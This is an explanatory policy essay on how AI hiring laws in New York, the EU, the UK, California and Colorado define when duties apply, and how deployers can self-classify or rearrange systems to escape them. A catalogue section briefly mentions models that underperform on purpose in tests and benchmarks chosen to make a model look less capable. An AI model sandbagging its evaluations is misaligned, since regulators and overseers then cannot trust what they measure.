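# Writing AI regulatory triggers that deployers cannot define their way out of

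## What is a regulatory trigger, and how do deployers escape one?

A regulatory trigger is the condition that makes a law's duties apply. Every law on automated decisions contains one. Employers use software to sort job applicants, banks use it to price loans, and landlords, insurers and schools use it for other consequential decisions, meaning decisions about a person's access to work, credit, housing, care, education or similar goods. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have responded with duties such as bias audits, notices to applicants and human oversight. They don't want these duties to apply to simple tools such as pocket calculators, so each law covers only some systems and uses.

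Such a system usually involves two organisations. The provider (US state laws say "developer") develops it and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses it in its own work. Under many laws, one of the two also decides, without outside approval, whether its system meets the trigger. This is called self-classification, and it leaves the interpretation of the law to the organisation that would bear the cost of complying. A deployer that dislikes the answer can rename the system, add a step to the office routine or split up the software until the legal definition no longer fits, and the people the system scores may notice no difference.

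### The parts of a trigger

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is a good example because it is short and deals only with employment. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and candidates have received notice. Whether these requirements apply depends on what counts as such a tool. Much of that is set out in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which supplied definitions that the statute lacked.

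The Department limited the trigger to techniques that produce a prediction or classification and in which a computer at least partly determines which inputs to use and how much each counts. A points formula that a manager writes by hand is therefore not covered, even if its results are unfair. The output must also be "simplified", such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation, so software that only transcribes an interview does not qualify.

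The trigger also depends on the kind of decision, here hiring and promotion. The Department included early sorting, so an employer that screens CVs with a tool needs the audit even if people make the final choice. The statute also requires the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the Department reduced to three cases: the employer relies on the score alone, weights it more than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Other statutes set the required influence differently.

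Some triggers are numerical thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into a more heavily regulated class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

Finally, somebody has to judge whether a system meets these criteria. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act does not require a regulator's approval before a system goes on the market. The judgment is often hard even for people with no stake in it. The same paper cites a 2023 exercise by the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation, in which experts tried to sort 106 uses of AI into the draft Act's risk categories and could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of them. With that much doubt, even an honest provider has to guess, and a self-interested one has plenty of room to choose the classification that suits it.

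### One hiring system, arranged four ways

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, and software scores each one from 0 to 100. A recruiter reads only the top 500, and the employer interviews 50 people. Of the 9,950 applicants rejected before the interviews, the recruiter read the applications of 450, and no human read the other 9,500. The software made about 95 percent of the rejections, and New York's trigger covers it.

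Now the employer, or its supplier, rearranges things.

- (a) The vendor rewrites its terms of use. The score becomes an "insight", and the terms exclude use in hiring. The employer goes on sorting by it. This is aimed at laws like the AI Act, where, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, classification depends on what a system is for and hardly at all on how it works. The Act has a partial answer: a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and providers have to think about foreseeable uses too. So on paper the duties move to the employer. If the employer also maintains that it only consults "insights", nobody performs them.

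- (b) A person approves each rejection. At five seconds apiece, 9,500 rejections take a little over 13 hours of clicking. Reading the same applications for three minutes each would take 475 hours, or about twelve working weeks. This arrangement is aimed at laws that apply only when no human being takes part in the decision.

- (c) The employer replaces the scorer with three vendors' modules. One tags the skills in each CV, another rates how well the tags match the job advertisement, and the last sorts the applicants by a fixed formula. If the modules reproduce the old calculation, the same 500 people come out on top. Each vendor can argue that its own piece decides nothing, and the last module looks a good deal like a spreadsheet, which the New York statute names among the things that are ordinarily not covered tools.

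- (d) The employer cuts the score's nominal weight to just below that of another criterion. Say the score now counts for 49 percent and "meets the minimum requirements" for 51 percent, with 100 points for yes and 0 for no. Nearly everybody who applies meets the requirements, so nearly everybody gets the same 51 points. An applicant with a score of 90 ends up on 95.1 and one with a score of 80 on 90.2. The order is the order of the scores, as before.

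The last escape relies on the wording of the New York rule. In *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, the law firm Gibson Dunn read the rule as apparently permitting use without an audit wherever the output falls outside the Department's three cases. Relying on that reading is risky, because the Department could reply that the combined figure is itself a ranking and that the employer relies on that ranking alone, though someone would have to examine the formula to show this.

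### Avoidance and evasion

The employer could also keep the original system, knowing that the law covers it, and tell the city that it uses no such tool. That would be evasion, which breaks the rule, whereas avoidance stays within the letter of a rule to escape it. The distinction comes from tax, where the UK government's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) describes evasion as always illegal and avoidance as bending the rules for an advantage "that Parliament never intended". The two can be hard to tell apart in practice because, as Transparency International's *Tax Evasion* notes, intention is hard to prove. For example, arrangement (b) may be lawful if the reviewer really can reject the software's advice, but if the employer has told her to always accept it, its statement that a person decides is close to a lie.

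In *Legal Perspectives on the Enactment and Interpretation of General Anti-Avoidance Tax Laws* (2025), the tax scholar Craig Elliffe borrows an example of pure tax avoidance from Christine Osterloh-Konrad. Germany lets people deduct the interest on a loan for a flat they rent out, but not on a loan for their own home. Two families buy identical flats in a new building and rent them to each other. Each family lives in a flat just like the one it bought and deducts its interest, without hiding or misdescribing anything.

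Lawyers also use a wider term, regulatory arbitrage. Victor Fleischer, in an abstract posted on TaxProf Blog (2010), applies it to parties who exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. Here the gap matters more than the motive. An employer that responds to a hiring law by having recruiters read all 10,000 applications has also changed its system to avoid the trigger, but legislators would probably welcome that. The four rearrangements differ because they leave the treatment of applicants unchanged.

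### Why staying outside pays

Most of these laws impose their duties all at once when a system crosses a threshold. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems face mandatory requirements, while the Act merely encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems below that threshold, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) cite estimates that compliance costs as much as €400,000 for some systems and increases development costs by as much as 17 percent. Fines under the Act reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue for the most serious violations. They argue that this combination makes avoidance attractive, because it lets firms escape the costs of compliance without risking the fines for open defiance.

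One can write the firm's calculation down. Let C be the cost of complying, R the cost of rearranging the system (including any loss in how well it works), p the chance that an authority rejects the arrangement, and F what the firm then has to pay. Rearranging is the cheaper course when

R + pF < C.

In the hiring example, R is tiny, whether it takes a rewritten contract, 13 hours of clicking, or two changed numbers in a formula. Because the duties all apply at once, the smallest change that avoids the trigger saves all of C. If the duties instead grew in proportion to the score's weight, cutting that weight from 51 to 49 percent would save the employer only about 4 percent of C, which would hardly be worth the effort.

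The wording of the trigger affects p. Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a ban on dangerous driving. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when they get their content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules are harder to write, but standards are harder to interpret and apply, and people are more likely to follow a command when they can easily find out what it means.

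That last advantage also helps employers avoid a rule, because an employer that can easily learn what the rule requires can just as easily learn where it stops. In New York, "substantially assist" was a standard until the Department turned it into three defined cases, and arrangement (d) makes sense only because of the second. Leaving the phrase vague might have kept a careful employer well clear of the line. But in Kaplow's account an adjudicator eventually gives a standard its meaning, while under self-classification the employer does so first, and its reading stands unless someone challenges it. I think most people, including me, would interpret "substantially" in their own favor if they had to pay for the audit.

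### A catalogue of moves

*Red Teaming AI Policy* is the fullest attempt to list such conduct. In it, Yew and colleagues search the AI Act for loopholes the way security researchers search software for vulnerabilities. They borrow the word "avoision" for behaviour between avoidance and evasion. Their list includes only moves that comply with the letter of the Act, run against its intent, and make economic sense for the firm. They sort these moves into three tiers by how much of the Act the firm escapes.

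In the scope tier, the firm avoids the Act entirely. It might add a "human veneer" by placing a person on top of the software so that the system no longer looks machine-based or autonomous. It might instead add a software veneer by wrapping a model in ordinary rule-based code, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A provider could also keep its model abroad and have people there turn the outputs into decisions that affect Europeans.

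In the exemptions tier, the firm stays within the Act's field but claims an exemption for scientific research or open-source release, while giving little back to science or to other developers. In the categories tier, it accepts that the Act applies but seeks a less strictly regulated category. A provider can describe a product for schools as a general-purpose model, select benchmarks that make a model look less capable, or train just under the computing threshold. It can also define the intended purpose so narrowly that any customer who does something useful with the product takes on the provider's duties.

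Arrangement (a) is the narrowed purpose, and (b) is a human veneer. The splitting in (c) resembles the software veneer. Paz (2025) describes splitting more directly in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, warning that firms may fragment, modularise or rebrand high-risk systems to fall below thresholds, though he argues this without giving cases. Arrangement (d) resembles training just under the computing limit.

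Yew and colleagues say their entries are mostly hypotheses, since the Act is new, courts have yet to interpret it, and they found little documented avoidance of it. They therefore support the list with parallels from other fields. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, they report, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get similar crops that did not legally count as modified. Chrysler designed a small 2001 car to qualify as a light truck, a class with easier environmental rules. The parallel closest to the hiring case is an argument they cite that makers of medical software in the United States can sometimes escape device regulation by having a clinician receive the output.

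The catalogue's parallels vary in quality. Volkswagen's emissions software, its parallel for models that underperform on purpose in tests, was plainly illegal, so it is a precedent for evasion. The human veneer may also be weaker against the AI Act than the catalogue suggests, because the Act's definition of an AI system lists recommendations among the outputs, and a recommendation implies a person who receives it. The catalogue does show that the openings exist and that firms elsewhere have used similar ones. Measured evidence on organisations that classified their own systems comes mainly from other laws, including New York's.

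### Why tax is the comparison

Tax law has dealt with this conduct for longer than any other field. Elliffe mentions records, some 6,000 years old, of a Mesopotamian king who fined people for swimming across a river to avoid the ferry toll. Modern tax systems are exposed because, as *General Anti-Avoidance Rules as Regulatory Rules of the Fiscal System* explains, tax law operates on the legal description of a transaction, which can differ greatly from its economic substance. Taxpayers exploit the difference. AI triggers are exposed in the same way when they rely on descriptions such as "intended purpose", "reviewed by a person" and "weighted less than", which the deployer or its supplier writes.

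Better drafting has not closed the gap. Elliffe quotes the Oxford scholar Judith Freedman's observation that excessive detail in tax legislation often increases the opportunities for avoidance. Many countries have therefore added a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), a statutory power to cancel the benefit of abusive arrangements across a whole field of tax. Australia has had one in its federal income tax since 1915. *Australia's GAAR Turns 40* (Stewart, 2021) recounts how Parliament replaced it in 1936 and again in 1981, after courts had read the earlier versions narrowly and avoidance schemes had spread through the 1970s.

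The comparison is limited because a tax authority usually starts with a return and an amount of money it expects to find. An employer that decides its scoring tool falls outside New York's law files nothing, and the city has no missing money to look for.

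## What do current laws count as a machine's decision?

How easily an employer can reach that conclusion depends on how the law describes the software's role in a decision. Some laws impose duties only when no human took part, others when the software's output outweighed everything else, and still others when it made some real difference. The EU's AI Act classifies software by the kind of task it performs. To compare these laws, suppose the employer in the hiring example recruits in Paris, London, Los Angeles, New York and Denver, and uses the original system, before any rearrangement, in every city.

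The rejected applicants then fall into two groups, the 9,500 whose applications nobody read and the 450 from the top 500 whose applications the recruiter read and rejected. In this example, her screen shows the score beside each application while she reads.

### Decisions that no human being took

The narrowest trigger is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, so the article covers the 9,500. The employer could reply that a person chose to stop at 500, but that reply probably fails because she chose the number for the whole pool and nobody considered any of the 9,500 individually.

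A human did decide about the 450, so Article 22 normally doesn't apply to them. In 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks, that the agency's calculation was itself the decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, Article 22 might cover some of the 450 if the recruiter hardly ever departs from the score.

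Falling under Article 22 doesn't make the screening unlawful. The article allows solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need fully automated sifting to reach a shortlist. The employer would still have to let rejected applicants have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

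In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would replace the right with a list of conditions under which a company may take such decisions. It would also let the company use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead. The word "solely" would remain, so the article would cover the same decisions, but companies would find them easier to justify. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Parliament and the Council adopted in 2026, is a separate regulation that amends the AI Act. The current Article 22 remains in force until they also agree on the GDPR proposal.

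The United Kingdom kept "solely" and defined it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking ...". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision came about through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. In London, the definition therefore covers the 9,500 but not the 450, provided the recruiter's reading was meaningful.

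The same Act also eased the rules for automated decisions. A British company no longer needs one of the three GDPR exceptions to automate a decision, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It has to inform people, hear their objections and offer human intervention. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, so the definition can change without another Act of Parliament.

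California's privacy agency finished its regulations in 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. These rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". The agency defined substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement", which is narrower than the word "substantially" suggests. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

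The agency's earlier draft, from 2024, also covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" human decisions, meaning that a person treats the output as "a key factor". Its example was a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision. Under that text, the 450 would have been covered whenever the recruiter relied mainly on the score. The agency dropped the phrase after businesses and the governor objected. As a result, a competent recruiter in Los Angeles with real authority can rely mainly on the score for every application, and the regulations will not apply to her decisions.

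### New York's three cases

New York City's law sets a lower threshold for the software's role in a decision. The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" in three ways: to "rely solely" on the output, to use it "weighted more than any other criterion in the set", or to use it "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors", including conclusions that people reached.

Under New York City's law, the cut from 10,000 to 500 clearly counts as sole reliance. Once the employer screens with the tool, it needs the audit and owes notice to every candidate in the city. Because these duties depend on using the tool, the 450 rejected after that cut get the same protection as everyone else. Article 22 of the GDPR instead applies to one decision about one person, so the employer has to sort its applicants into those a machine rejected and those a person rejected.

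The rule about weights is easier to apply to a formula than to a person's judgment. If software adds up four criteria, anyone with the formula can see which one counts most, though the stated weights may not mean much. A recruiter who glances at a score while reading a CV has no formula. She might not know whether the score or the applicant's last job mattered more to her, and it's hard to see how an auditor would find out.

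### Colorado's two definitions

Colorado has passed two versions of its AI law. The first, the 2024 Act (SB 24-205), covered AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. The bar for "substantial" was low, since a factor qualified if it came from an AI system, assisted in making the decision, and was "capable of altering the outcome".

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals that text and replaces it for decisions made from 1 January 2027. Under the new text, the software must "materially influence" the decision. This means its output must be "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) that the deployer uses in making the decision, and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". Incidental, trivial and clerical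 uses don't count.

A system is no longer covered just because it could have changed the result. Under the 2024 wording, someone trying to prove coverage could check whether the employer's procedure allowed a different result if an applicant's score changed. Under the 2026 wording, they need evidence that the employer actually used the score and that the outcome depended on it.

How much harder that is depends on how courts read the second part. Suppose the recruiter writes down a provisional verdict on each of the 500 applications before the score appears, and changes 20 of them after seeing it. The 2024 Act would have covered all 500 decisions, since the score could have altered any of them. On a strict reading of "affects the outcome", the 2026 Act covers only those 20, because the other 480 would have come out the same way without the score. On a looser reading it covers all 500, because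 the statute lists scoring itself as a way of affecting the outcome and mentions changes in how a decision is made. The text supports either reading, though the list of examples would be odd if each item also needed proof that the result would have been different.

Under the strict reading, the employer could dispute even some of the 9,500 cases. If an applicant lacked a licence that the job requires, the employer could argue that her low score made no difference because she would have lost under any procedure. That argument fails under the looser reading, because the ranking was the whole procedure.

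Few employers will record a verdict before the score appears, so nobody could say which 20 decisions changed. The employer holds the evidence that does exist, such as cut-off scores and how often recruiters override the software. The Act requires deployers to keep records for three years, but "deployer" means someone who deploys a covered system. An employer that has decided its system isn't covered will see no reason to keep those records.

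Applicants can't sue under the new Act. Only the Attorney General's office can enforce it, and until 2030 it must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The definition still matters in private lawsuits under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, which continues to apply. If a covered system materially influenced the decision, the Act divides fault between the system's developer and the company that used it. The developer is liable only to the extent that its system materially influenced the decision.

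The Attorney General can narrow the uncertainty by making rules on what "materially influence" means, which may include "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". A presumption that any score used to shortlist applicants affects the outcome would remove most of what the Attorney General's lawyers have to prove. These rules are optional, but the Act requires others by 1 January 2027 on what employers must tell rejected people, and on those people's rights to correct data and obtain human review. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

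### What Colorado leaves out

The 2026 Act has a long list of exclusions, and some go beyond simple tools such as calculators. The first group lists fourteen technologies, including databases, spell-checkers, firewalls and spreadsheets that require human analysis and contain no machine learning. Another covers routine matters such as scheduling, customer service triage and workflow management, so long as they don't materially influence who gets the job, loan or flat. The Act also excludes advertising, search, content moderation, fraud prevention, cybersecurity and checks against money laundering. Insurers already subject to the state's insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most of the Act applies to health-care organisations only when they act as employers.

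Two exclusions matter more for hiring. One removes from the definition of a consequential decision any use of software to summarise, organise or present information for human review, provided the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The other removes from the definition of the technology itself any tool that an individual uses "solely" for tasks like summarising, drafting or routing information, where a person then reviews the administrative processing. This second exclusion has no condition about influence, though a summary that leaves out an applicant's best job could get her rejected just as a low score could. An employer that relies on summaries will prefer the second exclusion, and anyone challenging the employer would have to argue that software which selects what the reader sees does more than "solely" summarise.

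Chat software that gives consumers information or recommendations is also excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids such use. The vendor can meet the policy condition by writing a sentence. But "intended by a person" seems to include the customer, so an employer that sets out to screen applicants with a chatbot should lose the exclusion regardless of the vendor's terms.

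The Act also defines "meaningful human review", but uses it differently. In London and Los Angeles, a competent reviewer takes the decision outside the automated-decision rules. In Denver, the employer owes review only after a covered system has harmed someone, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Adding a recruiter therefore doesn't by itself take the employer outside the Act. She would have to reduce the software's influence to something trivial.

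### The EU's list and its filter

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Under employment, it names systems for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that target job advertisements, filter applications or "evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. The filter in Article 6(3) lets a provider declare a listed system not high-risk if its task meets one of four conditions. The provider judges this for itself, but must document its reasoning and register the system.

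The fullest official reading of these provisions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a person's presence doesn't change a system's purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification", and a provider can't avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. That involvement can matter only as evidence that the software's own task is minor.

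The draft isn't binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, although the firm expects national regulators to follow the Commission. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, mentions no adoption, so the May text still appears to be current. The rules for listed systems apply only from 2 December 2027, which leaves time to finalise the draft, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated research note *AI Act* (2025).

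The first way to pass the filter is to perform a "narrow procedural task". The European Commission has in mind software that converts files, detects duplicates or sorts documents into fixed categories. A program that sorts school applications by the grade the child is applying for would pass. A program that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful", or scores or ranks them, would fail because its value judgment shapes the assessment.

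The next condition covers software that improves "the result of a previously completed human activity". A person must have reached a result before the software starts. The software may then clarify or check that result, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished report. If it produces a substantially different answer, it has replaced the person's work. The draft stresses that legislators chose "improve" over "review". The change must not affect anyone's rights or economic position.

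Software may also detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. This is the most permissive of the four conditions, because what the software finds may lead a person to reverse an earlier decision. The European Commission requires that the human assessment be complete, that the software only compare it with earlier ones, and that any change follow a proper human review that re-examines the original evidence. A tool that audits past hiring for bias on anonymised data meets this condition, but software that learns criteria from old decisions and proposes a new outcome does not.

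The last condition covers a "preparatory task" to an assessment, such as indexing, searching or linking files. Software can show an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines and still qualify, because this information is general rather than specific to the case. It does not qualify if it recommends an answer or evaluates the particular applicant.

A provider needs to meet only one of the four conditions, and according to the draft there is no separate assessment of whether the system is risky. The European Commission also wants the conditions read narrowly and in light of the opening words of Article 6(3), under which an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. So although the conditions describe types of task, the system's influence affects how they are interpreted. A provider whose software fits the words "narrow procedural task" but in fact decides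 who gets an interview shouldn't expect to keep the exemption. *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) warns clients that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

### The bar on profiling

Even a system that meets a condition for exemption stays high-risk if it profiles people. The AI Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the European Commission breaks into three elements. The processing must be automated, use personal data, and aim to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. AI systems always meet the first. Predicting how well somebody would do a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height without drawing any conclusion from it may not be.

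The bar on exempting systems that profile people doesn't protect only applicants. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses software to find recruiting decisions that deviate from past practice. Such software would ordinarily be exempt, but this software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the exemption doesn't apply.

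The bar clearly applies to the hiring system, because its score from 0 to 100 evaluates each applicant using her personal data. The score wouldn't meet any of the four conditions either. The draft describes almost the same system, a tool that matches CVs to job descriptions and ranks candidates while recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. It treats that tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input.

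Some of the European Commission's examples are harder to tell apart. The Commission would exempt software that extracts information from CVs into a searchable database, but not a sourcing tool that returns a shortlist of profiles matching a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience. In both cases a recruiter enters criteria and gets back a subset of candidates. The difference may be that the sourcing tool determines what counts as a match while the database only retrieves what the recruiter specified, but that difference is small once the database ranks its results by relevance. Job descriptions raise a similar problem. Software that writes one from a recruiter's list of required skills is exempt, but software that works out the required skills itself is high-risk.

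### The hiring system under every test

The table gives the verdicts on the unaltered system. It includes two texts that never became law or will not remain law, because they show what the rewriting changed.

| Test | What the software's output must do | The 9,500 nobody read | The 450 the recruiter read and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Be the sole basis of the decision | Covered | Not covered, unless she draws strongly on the score |
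| UK Act of 2025 | Decide without meaningful human involvement | Covered | Not covered if her reading is meaningful |
| California, final rules | Replace the human decision-maker | Covered | Not covered if she understands the output, reviews it with other information and can change the result |
| California, 2024 draft | Be at least a key factor | Covered | Covered if the score was a key factor for her |
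| New York City | Stand alone, carry the most weight or overrule other conclusions | Covered | Covered, because the duties attach to the tool |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Assist, and be capable of altering the outcome | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, 2026 Act | Be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome | Covered | Covered if the score affected her choice |
| EU AI Act | Perform a listed task that the filter doesn't exempt | High-risk | High-risk, because the class attaches to the system |

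Every law covers the plain version, so an employer that wants to avoid the laws has to change something. Which change would work depends on the causal question behind each test, as a different way of hiring shows. Suppose the recruiter reads all 10,000 applications carefully. She marks each applicant's work sample and experience, then combines those marks with the software's score, weighting all three equally.

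In Paris, London and Los Angeles, the data protection rules on automated decisions no longer apply, because the software isn't the sole cause of any outcome. They would not apply even if the score settled who got an interview in hundreds of close cases. New York's law no longer applies either, because the score is used alongside other criteria, overrules nothing, and doesn't outweigh every other criterion, since two others have the same weight. In Denver, the score is plainly more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome at least in the close cases, so the 2026 Act applies to those and probably to all cases. Nothing has changed under the AI Act, since the software still evaluates candidates.

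Colorado's test also differs from the AI Act's because it depends on how a system is used, while the AI Act's depends on the system's intended purpose. If an employer buys a ranking tool and its recruiters ignore the rankings, the tool is still high-risk in the EU, but it falls outside the Colorado Act because it did not influence a decision. If a recruiter instead pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten, the Colorado Act applies. Under the AI Act, the chatbot's provider has not supplied a high-risk system because it did not intend that use, and any duties fall on the employer that changed the purpose.

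## What happened when organisations classified their own systems?

All of these laws cover the plain hiring system, but under most of them the employer makes the first judgement about whether it is covered. Evidence of how organisations have used that freedom comes from New York City's hiring law, governments' inventories of their own software, and American overtime law, which researchers have measured best.

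Much of the evidence is the absence of something, such as a posted audit. If the employer in the hiring example has no bias audit on its website, a visitor can't tell why. The employer may not use scoring software. It may have cut the score's weight to 49 percent to escape the law, which is deliberate avoidance. It may have read the definition, asked a lawyer and concluded in good faith that the law doesn't apply, which is honest doubt. Or the law may plainly apply, and the employer may have ignored it or never heard of it, which is non-compliance.

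Clearer wording in a law helps employers who are unsure whether it applies to them. It does nothing about employers who ignore the law, and it may even help those trying to avoid it.

### New York's missing audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the bias audit summaries and candidate notices that New York's law makes public. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

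Only 18 of the 391 employers, fewer than 5 percent, had posted an audit, but that isn't a compliance rate because nobody knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. The rate would be 100 percent if only those 18 did, and roughly 9 percent if half of the 391 did. Employers have so much discretion over whether the law applies to them that the lack of a posted audit doesn't prove a violation.

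Nearly all the posted audits also reported good results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.76. American discrimination cases often use 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold, and almost every posted ratio was above it. The tools may have been fair by this measure. But an employer with a bad result has good reason to drop the tool, or to decide that it never met the definition, and then its figures are never posted. The researchers suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern.

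For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, which brought them closer to the reasoning behind these decisions. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool. They also concluded that the law left so much open that auditors, vendors and employers settled its meaning in practice, in ways that failed to protect applicants. There was also disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this was, and some of the people interviewed sell audits, so they would gain from a broader definition.

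In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results.

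The sample of 32 companies could not have included an employer that had decided it was outside the law, so the gap between 17 and 1 does not measure avoidance. The companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified them because they had published audits. They had all accepted, at least in practice, that the law applied to them, so the Comptroller probably found non-compliance or sloppy compliance. The gap also showed how weak the city's review was, since the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

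The city relied on complaints to find those employers, and Hoodline (2026) reports that the city received two during the audit period. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But when the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a perfect hotline would have had trouble finding them, because applicants who get no notice usually don't know that software scored them.

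Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that continues all year. In the first section's inequality, F was large enough to worry an employer, but p was close to zero.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so employers that declared nothing were still about as hard to find as before.

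The city's leadership has changed since then. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and early priorities that include algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These changes should raise p.

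### California's empty inventory

California has twice asked state agencies about their high-risk software. A 2023 statute requires the California Department of Technology to report each year on every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, develop or propose to buy. For the first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department surveyed 204 agencies. Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system. Public agencies might be expected to answer accurately, because they don't compete for customers and an inventory costs them much less than an audit costs an employer.

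The definition was fairly broad. It covers software derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a simplified output, such as a score, and that people use to "assist or replace" their own discretionary decisions. To be high-risk, a system must be used for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, education, jobs, health care or criminal justice. The system does not have to assist "substantially", so in this respect the definition is broader than New York's. It excludes calculators, databases and "other compilation of data", and an agency that wants to say it has no high-risk systems can argue that its systems fall under that last phrase.

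The inventory could be empty because each agency applied the definition to itself. An opinion article in CalMatters (2026) reports that a public records request for the underlying data returned one spreadsheet, with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" for each agency. The writers found no sign that the department had asked anything further.

The California Department of Technology's next inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June 2026 under the same statutory definition. It lists six systems in use, one in development and one abandoned trial, from four agencies. The prison department reported three tools, including COMPAS, which scores prisoners' needs and helps decide their rehabilitation programmes. The state university system reported software that flags possible cheating in exams and software that estimates whether a student used AI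 to write an essay. The employment department reported a tool that sorts unemployment claims by their risk of fraud.

Some of these systems were old. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the prison department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. Neither the definition nor the basic use of COMPAS had changed, so at least one of the department's two answers must have been wrong, almost certainly the earlier one. Deliberate avoidance seems unlikely, because the statute required a form and a description, and leaving a system out spared an agency little work. Inattention or an overly narrow reading of the definition seems more likely. This suggests that self-classification can miss obvious cases even where nobody gains much from missing them.

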